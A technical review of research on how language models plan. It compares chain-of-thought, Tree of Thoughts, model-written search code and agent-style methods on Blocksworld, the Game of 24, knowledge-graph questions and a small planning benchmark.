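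Repeated attempts are more informative because a model with the wrong method should keep failing on the same tasks, whereas a model that makes occasional slips should sometimes succeed. Borro, Riddle and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Reasoning Gap*, ran an experiment that allows this comparison and is the closest to a rerun of the block-stacking test on a reasoning model. They gave OpenAI's o1-mini a handwritten description of how to solve the tasks by unstacking everything and rebuilding, with a list of likely mistakes. When a plan failed, the model got up to four more attempts.

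| Blocks | Actions in shortest plan | No method, first attempt | With method, first attempt | With method, after retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | 16–18 | 30% | 98% | 100% |
| 10–12 | 30–32 | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| 18–19 | 40–44 | 0% | 70% | 100% |

Accuracy again fell as tasks grew larger, but o1-mini solved every failed task on retrying. Random errors would produce about the same result. If each attempt succeeded independently 70% of the time, five attempts would solve 99.8% of tasks. The retry prompts included the failed plan and the point where it broke down, but in a separate check on the small tasks, repeating the original prompt worked about as well as this feedback. So o1-mini had probably learned the method but applied it unreliably.

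The samples are small, with 50 tasks in the first row and 20 in each of the others. Borro and colleagues also described the method in instructions instead of working through examples, and o1-mini had already been trained to reason. GPT-4 may really have failed to learn the method in 2024.

Good instructions still had to come from a person. When the larger model o1 wrote the strategy, o1-mini solved an average of 46% of the small tasks on the first attempt. With the best of o1's three strategies, o1-mini solved 5% of the medium tasks and none of the large ones on the first attempt. Newer models seem to need less instruction, because Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini models used the unstack-and-rebuild method without being told to.

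A model may also make more mistakes as its own text gets longer. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on the unstack-and-rebuild method and ran them in a loop, giving the network only the instruction it needed next at each turn instead of everything written so far. It solved over 99% of new Blocksworld tasks. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the error rate per step stays constant with this short input but rises as irrelevant text accumulates. Their training data covered every number of blocks in the test, so the experiment shows that the network can reliably execute a learned method, but not that it can do so with more blocks than it was trained on.

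### Small models trained on letter puzzles

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4 or o1-mini was trained on, so it is hard to tell which tasks are new to them. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on artificial text. Each problem has a string of letters and a list of operations. One operation, here called rotation, replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other, here called shift, moves the first letter to the end. For "APPL", rotation gives "NCCY" and shift then gives "CCYN". The model has to write the intermediate string before the answer.

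The researchers then changed the task, the length or the format between training and testing. They also fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the same kind of data. The table shows how often every step and the answer were correct. A dash marks a condition without an exact figure.

| Test problems | Trained from scratch | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
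| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01% | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| Combination that includes an unfamiliar operation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unfamiliar operations only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 or 5 letters after training on 4 | 0% | – | – |
| One operation after training on two | – | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations after training on two | – | 0% | 0.3% |
| Noise in 5% of the prompt | – | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| Noise in 30% of the prompt | – | 1.1% | 0.2% |

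Zhao and colleagues conclude that CoT reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down under even moderate changes. In one of their examples, a model trained only on rotation followed by shift was told to rotate "HUSP" twice. It correctly wrote "UHFC" after the first rotation, but then shifted the letters and answered "HFCU". The right answer was "HUSP", because two rotations of 13 places cancel out.

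The rules "do the listed operations in order" and "always rotate, then shift" fit the training data equally well. The test shows that the network learned the second, simpler rule, which is why it appears not to follow instructions. The test does not show that CoT prevents a network from learning the general rule.

When the same operations appeared in reverse order, the models got every answer right but every intermediate step wrong. Rotation and shift give the same result in either order, so the models could reach the answer by writing the steps in the familiar order instead of the requested one. Zhao and colleagues call this reasoning unfaithful, although the written steps did lead to the answer.

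Further training with only about 0.015% new examples was enough for the models to handle an unfamiliar combination. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly enlarges the set of familiar problems. But these examples cover only a small fraction of the possible strings, so the models must have applied the new combination to many strings on which they had never seen it used. This is a limited kind of generalisation that a lookup table could not produce.

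They also offer a theorem. Let *R*ₜₑₛₜ be the expected error on test problems, *R*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ the average error on the training examples, *B* the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ the distance between the two distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With high probability,

*R*ₜₑₛₜ ≤ *R*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ + 2*B*Δ + a term that shrinks with more training examples

This is only an upper limit on the error. If the test combinations never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*, twice the worst error possible. The theorem is therefore consistent with both perfect performance and complete failure on new combinations, and the case against generalisation depends on the experiments.

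### Whether the results extend to large models

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects to drawing broad conclusions from such models. He argues that a network of about 600,000 parameters is too small to reason, and that people also do badly on unfamiliar problems. He adds that applying a fixed list of operations is computation rather than reasoning, since it never requires choosing between approaches or backtracking from a dead end.

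The objection about size is weaker now, because the current results include models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch as well as the two fine-tuned ones. But fine-tuning used about 3 million examples (24,000 steps of 128) in a very narrow format, which could have trained Llama and Qwen to write two steps whatever the prompt asked for. The fine-tuning results don't show how these models would respond to a few worked examples in a prompt. The objection about choice also remains, and it matters for planning because the model has to find the list of operations itself.

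Reinforcement learning has produced different results from training on fixed examples. Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that it can teach models new skills by combining ones they already have. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same family of string operations with models trained on combinations three levels deep. Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning substantially improved accuracy across different depths. These tasks closely resemble those that Zhao and colleagues' models failed.

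Studies disagree on how much a model must see before reinforcement learning. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), models that had seen only single operations scored 0% on a combination of two. Reinforcement learning did not help them, but it did help when the earlier training included a modest share of combined problems. *Select and Improve* (2026) found much the same with chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought large gains after fine-tuning that included two-part chains, but none after fine-tuning without chains, even though the model could solve the separate parts. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with the result of Yuan and colleagues.

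Countdown, a number puzzle, comes closer to planning because the model has to choose the operations. Given several numbers, it must combine them into an expression that equals a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning could solve puzzles with more numbers than in training and build expressions with unfamiliar structures. The models learned balanced expressions, which split the work evenly between two parts, before deeply nested ones. Among expressions of the same depth, they still struggled with those nested mostly on the right.

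## Tree of Thoughts and the Game of 24

The Game of 24 is similar to Countdown. A player gets four numbers and has to make 24 from them with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. The game is a very small planning task in which every plan has three actions. The state consists of the numbers still available, each action replaces two of them with their sum, difference, product or quotient, and the goal is to have only 24 left.

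*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 solved 4% of hard games of 24 with chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting and 74% with Tree of Thoughts (ToT). CoT follows a single line of steps to an answer. In ToT, a search program prompts the model for several possible next steps, has the model rate them, and continues from the best ones. The 70-point difference shrinks considerably when both methods get a similar amount of computation, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears that search makes a language model a better planner.

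### Propose, rate and keep the best

A "thought" is one intermediate step, and its size depends on the task. In the Game of 24 it is one equation together with the numbers left over. The search then runs as follows:

1. The program gives the model the available numbers and asks for possible next equations.
2. For each candidate, the model judges whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, and answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It does this three times, and the program combines the answers into a score.
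3. The program keeps the five candidates with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. The program repeats these steps from the five survivors until each has three equations. The model then writes the best result as a single expression.

The table shows some of the candidates for the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. The last column gives the correct verdict, which may differ from the model's rating.

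| Step | Candidate | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes |
| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes |
| 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 2, after 13 − 9 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | Yes |
| 2, after 13 − 9 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | No |
| 3, after 10 − 4 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | Goal reached |

The answer is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24. Some ratings are easy. For example, a single multiplication shows that 4 and 6 can make 24. But ruling out 10, 13 and 13 requires trying every combination, so a model that makes only a few quick attempts might reasonably answer "maybe".

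This procedure is usually called beam search, because it keeps a fixed number of candidates at each step. Yao and colleagues call it breadth-first search, which strictly means keeping every candidate. If poor ratings push all the workable starts out of the top five, the search cannot recover them.

### Success rates on 100 hard games

Yao and colleagues took the games from a website that orders 1,362 games by how long people take to solve them. They used numbers 901 to 1,000 and ran GPT-4 in May 2023.

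| Method | Games solved | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting, one attempt | 7.3% | – |
| CoT, one attempt | 4.0% | – |
| Self-consistency, most common of 100 CoT answers | 9.0% | – |
| Direct prompting, up to ten rounds of correction | 27% | – |
| Direct prompting, best of 100 attempts | 33% | $0.13 |
| CoT, best of 100 attempts | 49% | $0.47 |
| ToT, one candidate kept | 45% | – |
| ToT, five candidates kept | 74% | $0.74 |

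CoT did slightly worse than direct prompting on a single attempt. About 60% of the chains had already failed after their first equation, for example by starting with 4 + 9. CoT provided no way to undo that equation, so the remaining steps could not reach 24.

ToT helped much less on questions that GPT-4 could already answer with CoT. It raised accuracy from 86% to 90% on 100 school word problems from GSM8K, and from 82% to 83% on 100 StrategyQA questions.

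### A comparison at equal cost

The 4% figure is for a single attempt, while the 74% figure is for a search that calls the model repeatedly. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023), a later paper that proposes a rival search method with far fewer calls, puts the number at several hundred per game. A fairer test would give the simpler method the same number of calls and count a game as solved if any attempt is correct. This gives repeated attempts the advantage of an outside check on their answers, but a program can check an equation with very little computation.

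It is hard to say how many CoT attempts would match the budget of one ToT search, because the reported prices and token counts appear to conflict. At the listed prices, one ToT search costs as much as 157 CoT attempts. But Yao and colleagues also list fewer prompt and output tokens for ToT than for 100 CoT attempts, and fewer tokens should not cost more on the same model. Going by output tokens, one ToT search equals only about 82 attempts. At 100 CoT attempts, which is between these two estimates, the success rate is 49%, well below ToT's 74%.

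*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a much closer result on the same 100 games. With 150 direct attempts per game and a program to check the answers, the model solved 70%, only four games fewer than ToT. At the prices in the table, 150 direct attempts would cost about $0.20, roughly a quarter of the cost of ToT. This result is hard to reconcile with the 33% that direct prompting reached in 100 attempts, because another 50 attempts would not normally double the score. The prompt or the version of the model probably differed. ToT's advantage over repeated direct prompting may therefore range from large to negligible, depending on how good the direct attempts are.

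With 100 CoT attempts per game, GPT-4 solved 49% of the games. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance on every game, it would have solved 98%, so its chance must have been close to zero on about half of them. ToT prompts the model for several different next steps at once, which discourages it from writing the same bad start again.

Not all newer versions of the search have scored higher. Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026), in *Framework of Thoughts*, ran ToT on the same 100 games with GPT-4o, a later and cheaper model than the original GPT-4. ToT solved 63%, or 66% after they tuned the settings. Running the calls in parallel and reusing stored results cut the time for one game from 13 minutes to 22 seconds, and the cost from about 30 cents to 16 cents. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) describes a search that can follow a promising line to the goal and stop there, without completing each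 level first. It solved 81% of its games with about 15,300 tokens per game, fewer than ToT used in the same comparison.

### Where the gain comes from

The search program does some of the work that a chain of thought leaves to the model. It stores the alternatives and gives the model short questions about a few numbers. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* points out that answering these is much easier than producing a complete solution. ToT solved 45% of the games even when the program kept only one candidate at each step, so most of the gain over a single chain came from proposing several next steps and choosing among them. Keeping five candidates added the remaining 29 points.

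Backtracking made a clearer difference in crosswords, where a solution takes up to ten steps. Yao and colleagues used depth-first search, which keeps filling in the most promising word until the model judges that a remaining clue has become impossible, and then goes back. Across 20 small puzzles, ToT got 60% of the words right and CoT 15.6%. Without backtracking, ToT's score fell to 20%.

The crosswords also show that ratings can harm the search. GPT-4 treated the rare word "agend" as a misspelling of "agenda" and so rejected correct entries. When the program ignored the "impossible" ratings, the share of correct words fell to 41.5%, but the search reached the full solution of four puzzles, including three it had missed when it used those ratings.

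To compare the two roles in the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues gave one of them to the weaker GPT-3.5:

| | GPT-4 rates | GPT-3.5 rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 proposes | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 proposes | 31% | 19% |

A weaker rater lowered the score by 10 to 12 points, and a weaker proposer lowered it by 43 to 45. In *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined this difference more closely with freely available models. They replaced either the proposer or the rater with an artificial one whose accuracy they could set. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model proposed much better steps than an 8-billion-parameter one, but the two were about equally good at rating. The table gives the scores on the Game of 24 when language models filled both roles. The smallest rater was a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters.

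| Proposer | Direct | CoT | ToT, 2B rater | ToT, 8B rater | ToT, 70B rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.3% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 33.4% | 33.8% |

With the weak proposer, ToT did worse than direct prompting whichever model rated the steps. Chen and colleagues recommend a large model for proposing and a small one for rating. That is sound advice for saving money, but the quality of the ratings still matters. Replacing the 2-billion-parameter rater with the 8-billion one tripled the strong proposer's score, although the even larger model was no better at rating than the 8-billion one. In the experiments with artificial raters, accuracy also kept rising as the ratings improved.

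Choosing the first two equations was the hard part. Even with a perfect rater, fewer than a quarter of those proposed could still lead to 24. By the third equation, over 78% of the 8-billion-parameter model's proposals were good. Three correct equations completed the plan, but smaller models often failed to execute it, copying an example from the prompt instead of merging the equations into one expression.

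ToT helped less on a logic puzzle with three characters who each always lie or always tell the truth. It raised the larger Llama's score from 40% to 52% and the smaller one's from 18% to 21%. There are only two possibilities for each character, so a single chain already has a fair chance. By contrast, on tasks with an unlimited number of possible actions, Li and Tao (2026) found in *LiTS* that tree search suffered from too little variety in the proposals, not from poor ratings.

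### Having the model write the search program

None of this search is necessary for the Game of 24. There are 48 possible first steps, counting both orders of each pair, then 24 second steps and 8 third steps. That makes 9,216 sequences at most, and an ordinary program can try them all in a fraction of a second. It needs only a function that lists the next states and another that recognises the goal:

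```
def successors(numbers):
    for i, a in enumerate(numbers):
        for j, b in enumerate(numbers):
            if i == j:
                continue
            rest = [n for k, n in enumerate(numbers)
                    if k not in (i, j)]
            yield rest + [a + b]
            yield rest + [a - b]
            yield rest + [a * b]
            if b != 0:
                yield rest + [a / b]

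def is_goal(numbers):
    return len(numbers) == 1 and abs(numbers[0] - 24) < 1e-6
```

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Thought of Search*, propose asking a language model for these two functions and leaving the search to a standard algorithm. They judge search methods by soundness (every solution returned is correct) and completeness (the method finds a solution whenever one exists). ToT guarantees neither, because the model may make an arithmetic mistake, leave out a necessary step, or reject a state that leads to the goal. If the two functions are correct, an exhaustive search has both properties.

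On four representative search problems, the model-written functions solved every task after only a few calls to the model. Katz and colleagues report that the comparison methods, which call a model throughout the search, needed hundreds of thousands of calls and were much less accurate.

The results then depend on whether the code is correct. In the original experiments, a person reviewed the code and helped the model correct it. Cao, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Thought of Search*, replaced the person with automatic tests and still reached 100% on every problem with models of various sizes. Such tests seem very important, since Huang and colleagues' Qwen model often mistranslated planning tasks into code.

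In this approach, the language model describes the problem and the search algorithm finds the plan, so a perfect score is little evidence of the model's own ability to plan. Exhaustive search is practical for 9,216 sequences, but the number of states grows quickly with the size of a task, so larger tasks need good guidance about where to look first. For some tasks, nobody can write the functions. For example, a program cannot easily decide whether a word fits a crossword clue. Yao and colleagues say an advantage of ToT is that a model can rate steps in problems that have no formal description.

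The two approaches can also be combined. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) gives each partial plan the score used in many classical planners,

*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the cost of the steps taken so far and *h* an estimate of the cost still to come. In its Blocksworld example, the model proposes the moves and estimates *h*, while a simulator runs the moves and tests whether they reach the goal. The simulator makes the method sound. It is still not complete, because the search can only find plans made up of moves that the model proposes.

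### Locally attractive actions

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, make a more general case for search. They argue that step-by-step reasoning is a greedy policy, one that always takes the action with the best immediate score. If *û*(*s*, *a*) is the score of action *a* in state *s*, the policy is

*π*(*s*) = the action *a* with the highest *û*(*s*, *a*)

Such a policy does badly whenever an attractive action has bad consequences later, as picking up B first does in the three-block example. Wang and colleagues prove three propositions about the worst case:

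- For any score that prefers one action to another in some state, there is a task in which the greedy policy earns nothing and the best plan earns as much as one likes.
- For a beam search of any width that ranks partial plans by their accumulated scores, there is a task in which it discards the only good plan after the first action.
- There are tasks in which every policy of this kind earns nothing, but a policy that looks one step further ahead finds the best plan.

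A small example covers all three. Suppose that there are four possible first actions, and that each leads to a state with only one way to continue:

| First action | Immediate score | Reward after the next action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 10 |

The greedy policy takes A, B or C and ends with nothing. A beam search that keeps two candidates also drops D at once, since three others have higher scores. With one step of lookahead, the program follows each action to the next reward, finds totals of 0, 0, 0 and 10, and chooses D. A beam of four would also keep D, but adding more actions like A can always defeat a wider beam.

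Lookahead fails in the same way if the reward comes slightly later. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues consider a task of *H* actions, a program that looks *k* actions ahead, and a largest possible reward of *R*. They show that in the worst case the program falls short of the best plan by at least

*R* × ⌊(*H* − 1) / (*k* + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 21 actions, a lookahead of three and rewards of 10, the loss is 50. Looking further ahead reduces the worst case, but no fixed depth short of the whole task removes it.

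### Tests on knowledge graphs

Wang and colleagues used knowledge graphs to test whether models fall into such traps. Knowledge graphs are databases that link things, such as a film and its director, by named relations. A program answers a question by starting from something the question mentions and following relations until it reaches the answer. For every question, the researchers supplied a part of the graph certain to contain a path to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure.

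They compared four ways of choosing the next relation. The simplest took the one with the best immediate score. Beam search kept eight partial paths, and lookahead added up the scores over two steps. The fourth was their own method, FLARE, which works as follows:

1. A language model proposes up to eight actions in the current state.
2. The program simulates 16 possible futures, each up to three steps long. It favours actions that have done well so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
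3. The model compares the simulated paths and scores each one as a whole.
4. The program averages the scores of all paths that pass through each action, takes the best first action, and plans again from the new state.

In the table, a trap is a first action that has one of the best immediate scores but makes the answer unreachable or much further away. Recovery means reaching the answer after leaving the best path. The last three columns give accuracy on three sets of questions, averaged over four Llama and GPT-4o models and two agent programs.

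| Strategy | Chose a trap | Recovered | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best immediate score | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% |

FLARE did best on every measure. Using more tokens does not fully explain its advantage, because beam search and lookahead leveled off well below FLARE's accuracy as their token budgets grew. In one of the agent programs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama with FLARE nearly matched GPT-4o with the simplest strategy on CWQ (58.1% against 58.2%) and beat it on WebQSP (85.6% against 78.3%).

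The results are less clear about why. Beam search chose traps more often than the simplest strategy and still answered more questions correctly, so first-step traps cannot be the whole explanation. FLARE also uses a language model to judge each simulated path as a whole, while the other strategies add up scores for single steps. Some of FLARE's lead over lookahead may therefore come from better scores and not from the search. Most questions in WebQSP need one or two steps, and those in CWQ typically need two to four, so these experiments provide little evidence about plans with dozens of actions.

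Like ToT, FLARE depends on good proposals. When the program considered all available actions instead of the model's shortlist, it needed almost three times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. But FLARE can't evaluate an action that the model leaves off the shortlist, a drawback that Katz and colleagues found in other model-guided searches.

### Whether a long reasoning trace is greedy

The greedy policy describes well a model that names one action, takes it, and then names the next. It also fits the short chains in the Game of 24, where a model that began with 4 + 9 carried on to a wrong answer. But a model writing a reasoning trace doesn't have to commit to anything before the final answer. It can write 4 + 9 = 13, try 10, 13 and 13 without success, and start again with 13 − 9, with the failed attempt still in the text. *Algorithm of Thoughts* used this idea in 2023 by putting examples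 of people's search steps into the prompt, so that the model would search within a single text. One error it lists is that the model sometimes kept searching after finding the solution.

The proofs do not cover such a model. They start from a fixed score and then construct a task whose rewards do not affect that score. A model that reads the rules and the goal in its prompt can score the same action differently in different tasks, so we cannot hold its scores fixed while changing the rewards. The lookahead policy in the third proposition wins because it has access to extra information, namely the task's true rules and rewards.

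Greedily choosing one action at a time would be optimal if each action's score were the best total reward still obtainable after taking it. The quality of the choices therefore depends on how much the scores reflect later consequences. ToT's ratings are meant to include these consequences, since the model has to judge whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. Wang and colleagues nevertheless group ToT with the methods that rely on local judgements.

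Wang and colleagues' own results include a case against the broad claim. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding and moving an object, the step-by-step agent ReAct succeeded on 61.3% of tasks. Beam search raised this to 66.7% and FLARE to 77.8%. A model trained by reinforcement learning to think before it acts reached 77.4% without any search program, a difference from FLARE of less than one task out of 200. Wang and colleagues credit this model with "partial" lookahead, and so concede that reasoning can contain some planning. Corrêa and colleagues' result with Gemini 3.1 Pro is stronger evidence, because that model had no search program either.

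A trace that can explore may still do so badly, because nothing makes the model try every promising branch, and it can lose track of which ones it has ruled out. A search program keeps an exact record. None of the four models in the knowledge-graph experiments was a reasoning model, so those results don't measure how often a long trace avoids a trap. A direct test of the claim would be to give a reasoning model the same trap questions and count how often it takes the attractive first step.

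## Six prompting strategies tested on the same planning tasks

Neither the Game of 24 nor the knowledge-graph questions required long plans. In October 2026 Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested ToT, CoT and four other prompting strategies on the same 50 tasks. The shortest plans for the solvable tasks ranged from 2 to 63 actions. GPT-4o solved 57.5% of these tasks with direct prompting, 77.5% with CoT and 42.5% with ToT. The test was too small to confirm even differences of this size.

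### Plain-language tasks with a hidden formal model

The tasks come from five domains, each with eight solvable tasks and two unsolvable ones. Three domains are standard: Blocksworld, Gripper (a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms) and Logistics (trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages). The researchers wrote the other two, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. In Hospital, patients need suitable beds, and someone has to clean each bed before the next patient can use it. In LoadBalancing, servers share network traffic.

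Each task has a PDDL file that the models never see. GPT-5 translated the files into English, the researchers checked the translations by hand, and VAL checked every plan against the original file. In the first LoadBalancing task, servers 1 and 2 each handle one batch of traffic, and a third batch is waiting. The goal is to have all three batches on server 1 and server 2 switched off. Four actions are enough:

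1. Remove batch 2 from server 2.
2. Assign batch 2 to server 1.
3. Assign batch 3 to server 1.
4. Switch off server 2.

A server has to be empty before anyone can switch it off, so a plan that starts with the last action is invalid.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a cheaper version of each (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite). They avoided reasoning models, which did far better on harder tasks in experiments by Corrêa and colleagues. The results therefore don't show how well current models plan.

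### Success rates and token use

Every strategy ends with a request for a complete plan or the word "UNSOLVABLE". The strategies differ in what comes before that request:

- Direct prompting asks for the plan at once.
- CoT adds "Let's think step by step" and then asks for a plan based on the reasoning.
- Plan-and-Solve first asks for four to ten subgoals, without specific actions.
- Step-Back first asks for six to twelve constraints that matter for the task.
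- Self-Refine asks for a draft, has the same model criticise it, and asks for a revision, for up to three rounds.
- ToT searches over short sequences of actions.

The table gives the share of the 40 solvable tasks for which each model produced a valid plan. The last column is the average of the four models.

| Strategy | Tokens per task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Flash-Lite | Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
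| Direct | 1,500 | 12.5% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| CoT | 4,300 | 27.5% | 77.5% | 22.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 2,900 | 17.5% | 75.0% | 22.5% | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| Step-Back | 3,000 | 20.0% | 57.5% | 20.0% | 57.5% | 38.8% |
| Self-Refine | 7,100 | 7.5% | 57.5% | 22.5% | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| ToT | 32,300 | 17.5% | 42.5% | 15.0% | 35.0% | 27.5% |

CoT and Plan-and-Solve did best on average and used fairly little compute. Neither helped Flash-Lite, which did best with direct prompting. Self-Refine was a weak test of self-correction because its prompt limited criticism to errors of form, such as unknown names or missing arguments, so it could not repair a plan with faulty logic.

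Of the failed plans, 89% broke the rules by including an inapplicable action. Depending on the strategy, this happened in between 46% and 64% of the plans for solvable tasks. Plans that obeyed the rules but missed the goal were much rarer.

The number of actions was a poor guide to difficulty. At least one combination of model and strategy solved all eight solvable Logistics tasks, including the one that takes 63 actions. One Hospital task takes only six actions, but no combination solved it. Long Logistics and Gripper plans mostly repeat a simple pattern, whereas in Hospital each move can affect which beds are available later.

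### Why "no clear gain" does not mean no gain

To compare two strategies on the same tasks, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks where the results differ. With CoT, GPT-4o solved nine tasks that it had failed with direct prompting, and failed one that it had solved. If CoT made no difference, each of these ten tasks would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin flip. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

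*p* = 2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.02

This would normally count as significant, but the researchers made 20 such comparisons offline, and one or two of them may look significant by chance. They therefore applied the Holm correction, which requires the strongest result to have a *p* below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. Nine gains without a loss give *p* = 2 / 2⁹ ≈ 0.004, which is too high, and ten give 2 / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.002. So a strategy has to gain at least ten of the 40 tasks, or 25 percentage points, to pass. If it also loses one task, it has to gain 13.

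The tests would therefore usually miss a real improvement of 20 points. CoT raised success by 15 to 20 points for three of the four models, and testing each model separately doesn't account for this agreement. CoT probably helped those three models, but by an uncertain amount. The losses from ToT call for the same caution, since none of them was statistically significant either. The researchers ran each combination only once, so the tests also don't account for variation between runs.

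Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also conclude that success depended more on the model than on the strategy. Average success ranged from 17% to 61% across models and from 28% to 48% across strategies. This comparison depends heavily on which models they chose, and two of the four were cheaper versions of the other two.

### The version of Tree of Thoughts in this test

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote their own version of ToT. At each of six depths, the model proposes three continuations of one to three actions for each partial plan and rates them from 0 to 10. The program keeps the two partial plans with the highest total scores, and at the end the model completes the better one. This takes about 23 calls per task, each including the whole task description, so ToT used about 22 times as many tokens as direct prompting.

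Several features of this version may have lowered its score. Yao and colleagues kept five candidates in the Game of 24, and their model judged whether the goal was still within reach. In this version, the model instead rated whether the next few actions were likely to be valid and make progress, and the program added up the ratings. Wang and colleagues built their worst cases for this kind of search.

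The proposal prompt also asks for more actions every time and gives the model no way to stop. Six depths add at least six actions, but 11 of the 40 solvable tasks need five or fewer. On those tasks, the model had to add harmless actions or drop the extra ones at the end. The poor result is therefore much stronger evidence against this version of ToT than against search in general.

### Acting one step at a time

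In another 600 runs, the models acted as agents in a simulated version of each task. An agent could read the task, list the possible actions, look at the current state, take an action, or declare that it had finished. An inapplicable action ended the run. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues call this online planning, as opposed to offline planning, in which the model outputs a complete plan.

They prove that planning online can never be harder than planning offline in their set-up. An agent can read the whole task, work out a complete plan as it would offline, and then take the actions in order. Since each action has only one possible outcome, a valid plan also works in the simulator. The agent only needs enough calls to carry it out. For a solvable task whose shortest plan has *L* actions, the limit was

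*K* = max(20, 3*L*)

The LoadBalancing task above had a limit of 20 calls and takes nine: four to read the task, four actions and one to finish. Every valid offline plan in the study would have fitted within its task's limit.

The agents still did worse. ReAct writes a thought and then makes one call. Reflexion adds a memory of lessons from badly formed calls, and Critic has the same model approve each action before the agent takes it.

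| Method | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Flash-Lite | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, direct prompting | 12.5% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| Offline, best strategy | 27.5% | 77.5% | 25.0% | 65.0% |
| Online, ReAct | 7.5% | 40.0% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Online, Reflexion | 7.5% | 35.0% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| Online, Critic | 0.0% | 35.0% | 10.0% | 32.5% |

The agents looked at the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the runs with at least one action, they never looked at it. About two thirds of the runs on solvable tasks ended with an inapplicable action. Critic did not reduce these errors much. Because every rejected proposal used up a call, 15% of its runs on solvable tasks reached the call limit, compared with 0.6% for ReAct.

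Failing to look at the state does not explain why agents did worse than offline planners, which cannot look at it at all. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to actions before they had a complete plan. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the online task descriptions were also worded differently. For the LoadBalancing task, the offline text says that all three batches belong on server 1, while the online text says that the traffic should be on one server "if possible", so the agent has to infer which one. The proof shows that the online text contains enough information, but one wording may still be easier for models than the other.

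### Recognising that no plan exists

On the unsolvable tasks, the only correct answer was that no plan existed. The models gave that answer in 32 of 360 runs, or about 9%. In 1,440 runs on solvable tasks, they wrongly declared a task unsolvable once.

Offline, 13 of the 22 correct answers were for one Gripper task, in which neither gripper is free or holding a ball, so the robot can never pick one up. On the other nine tasks, the models were right in 9 of 216 runs. The Gripper task may be easier because a model only has to check the preconditions of one action, whereas other tasks require ruling out every possible path to the goal. But this can't fully explain the results, because no offline run recognised an unsolvable Blocksworld task. The changes that made tasks unsolvable included asking for a tower that loops back on itself, which a person would notice at once.

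The prompt may have discouraged models from correctly declaring a task unsolvable. It explained how to do so, but it also told models that were unsure to "make the safest progress" with actions they could justify.

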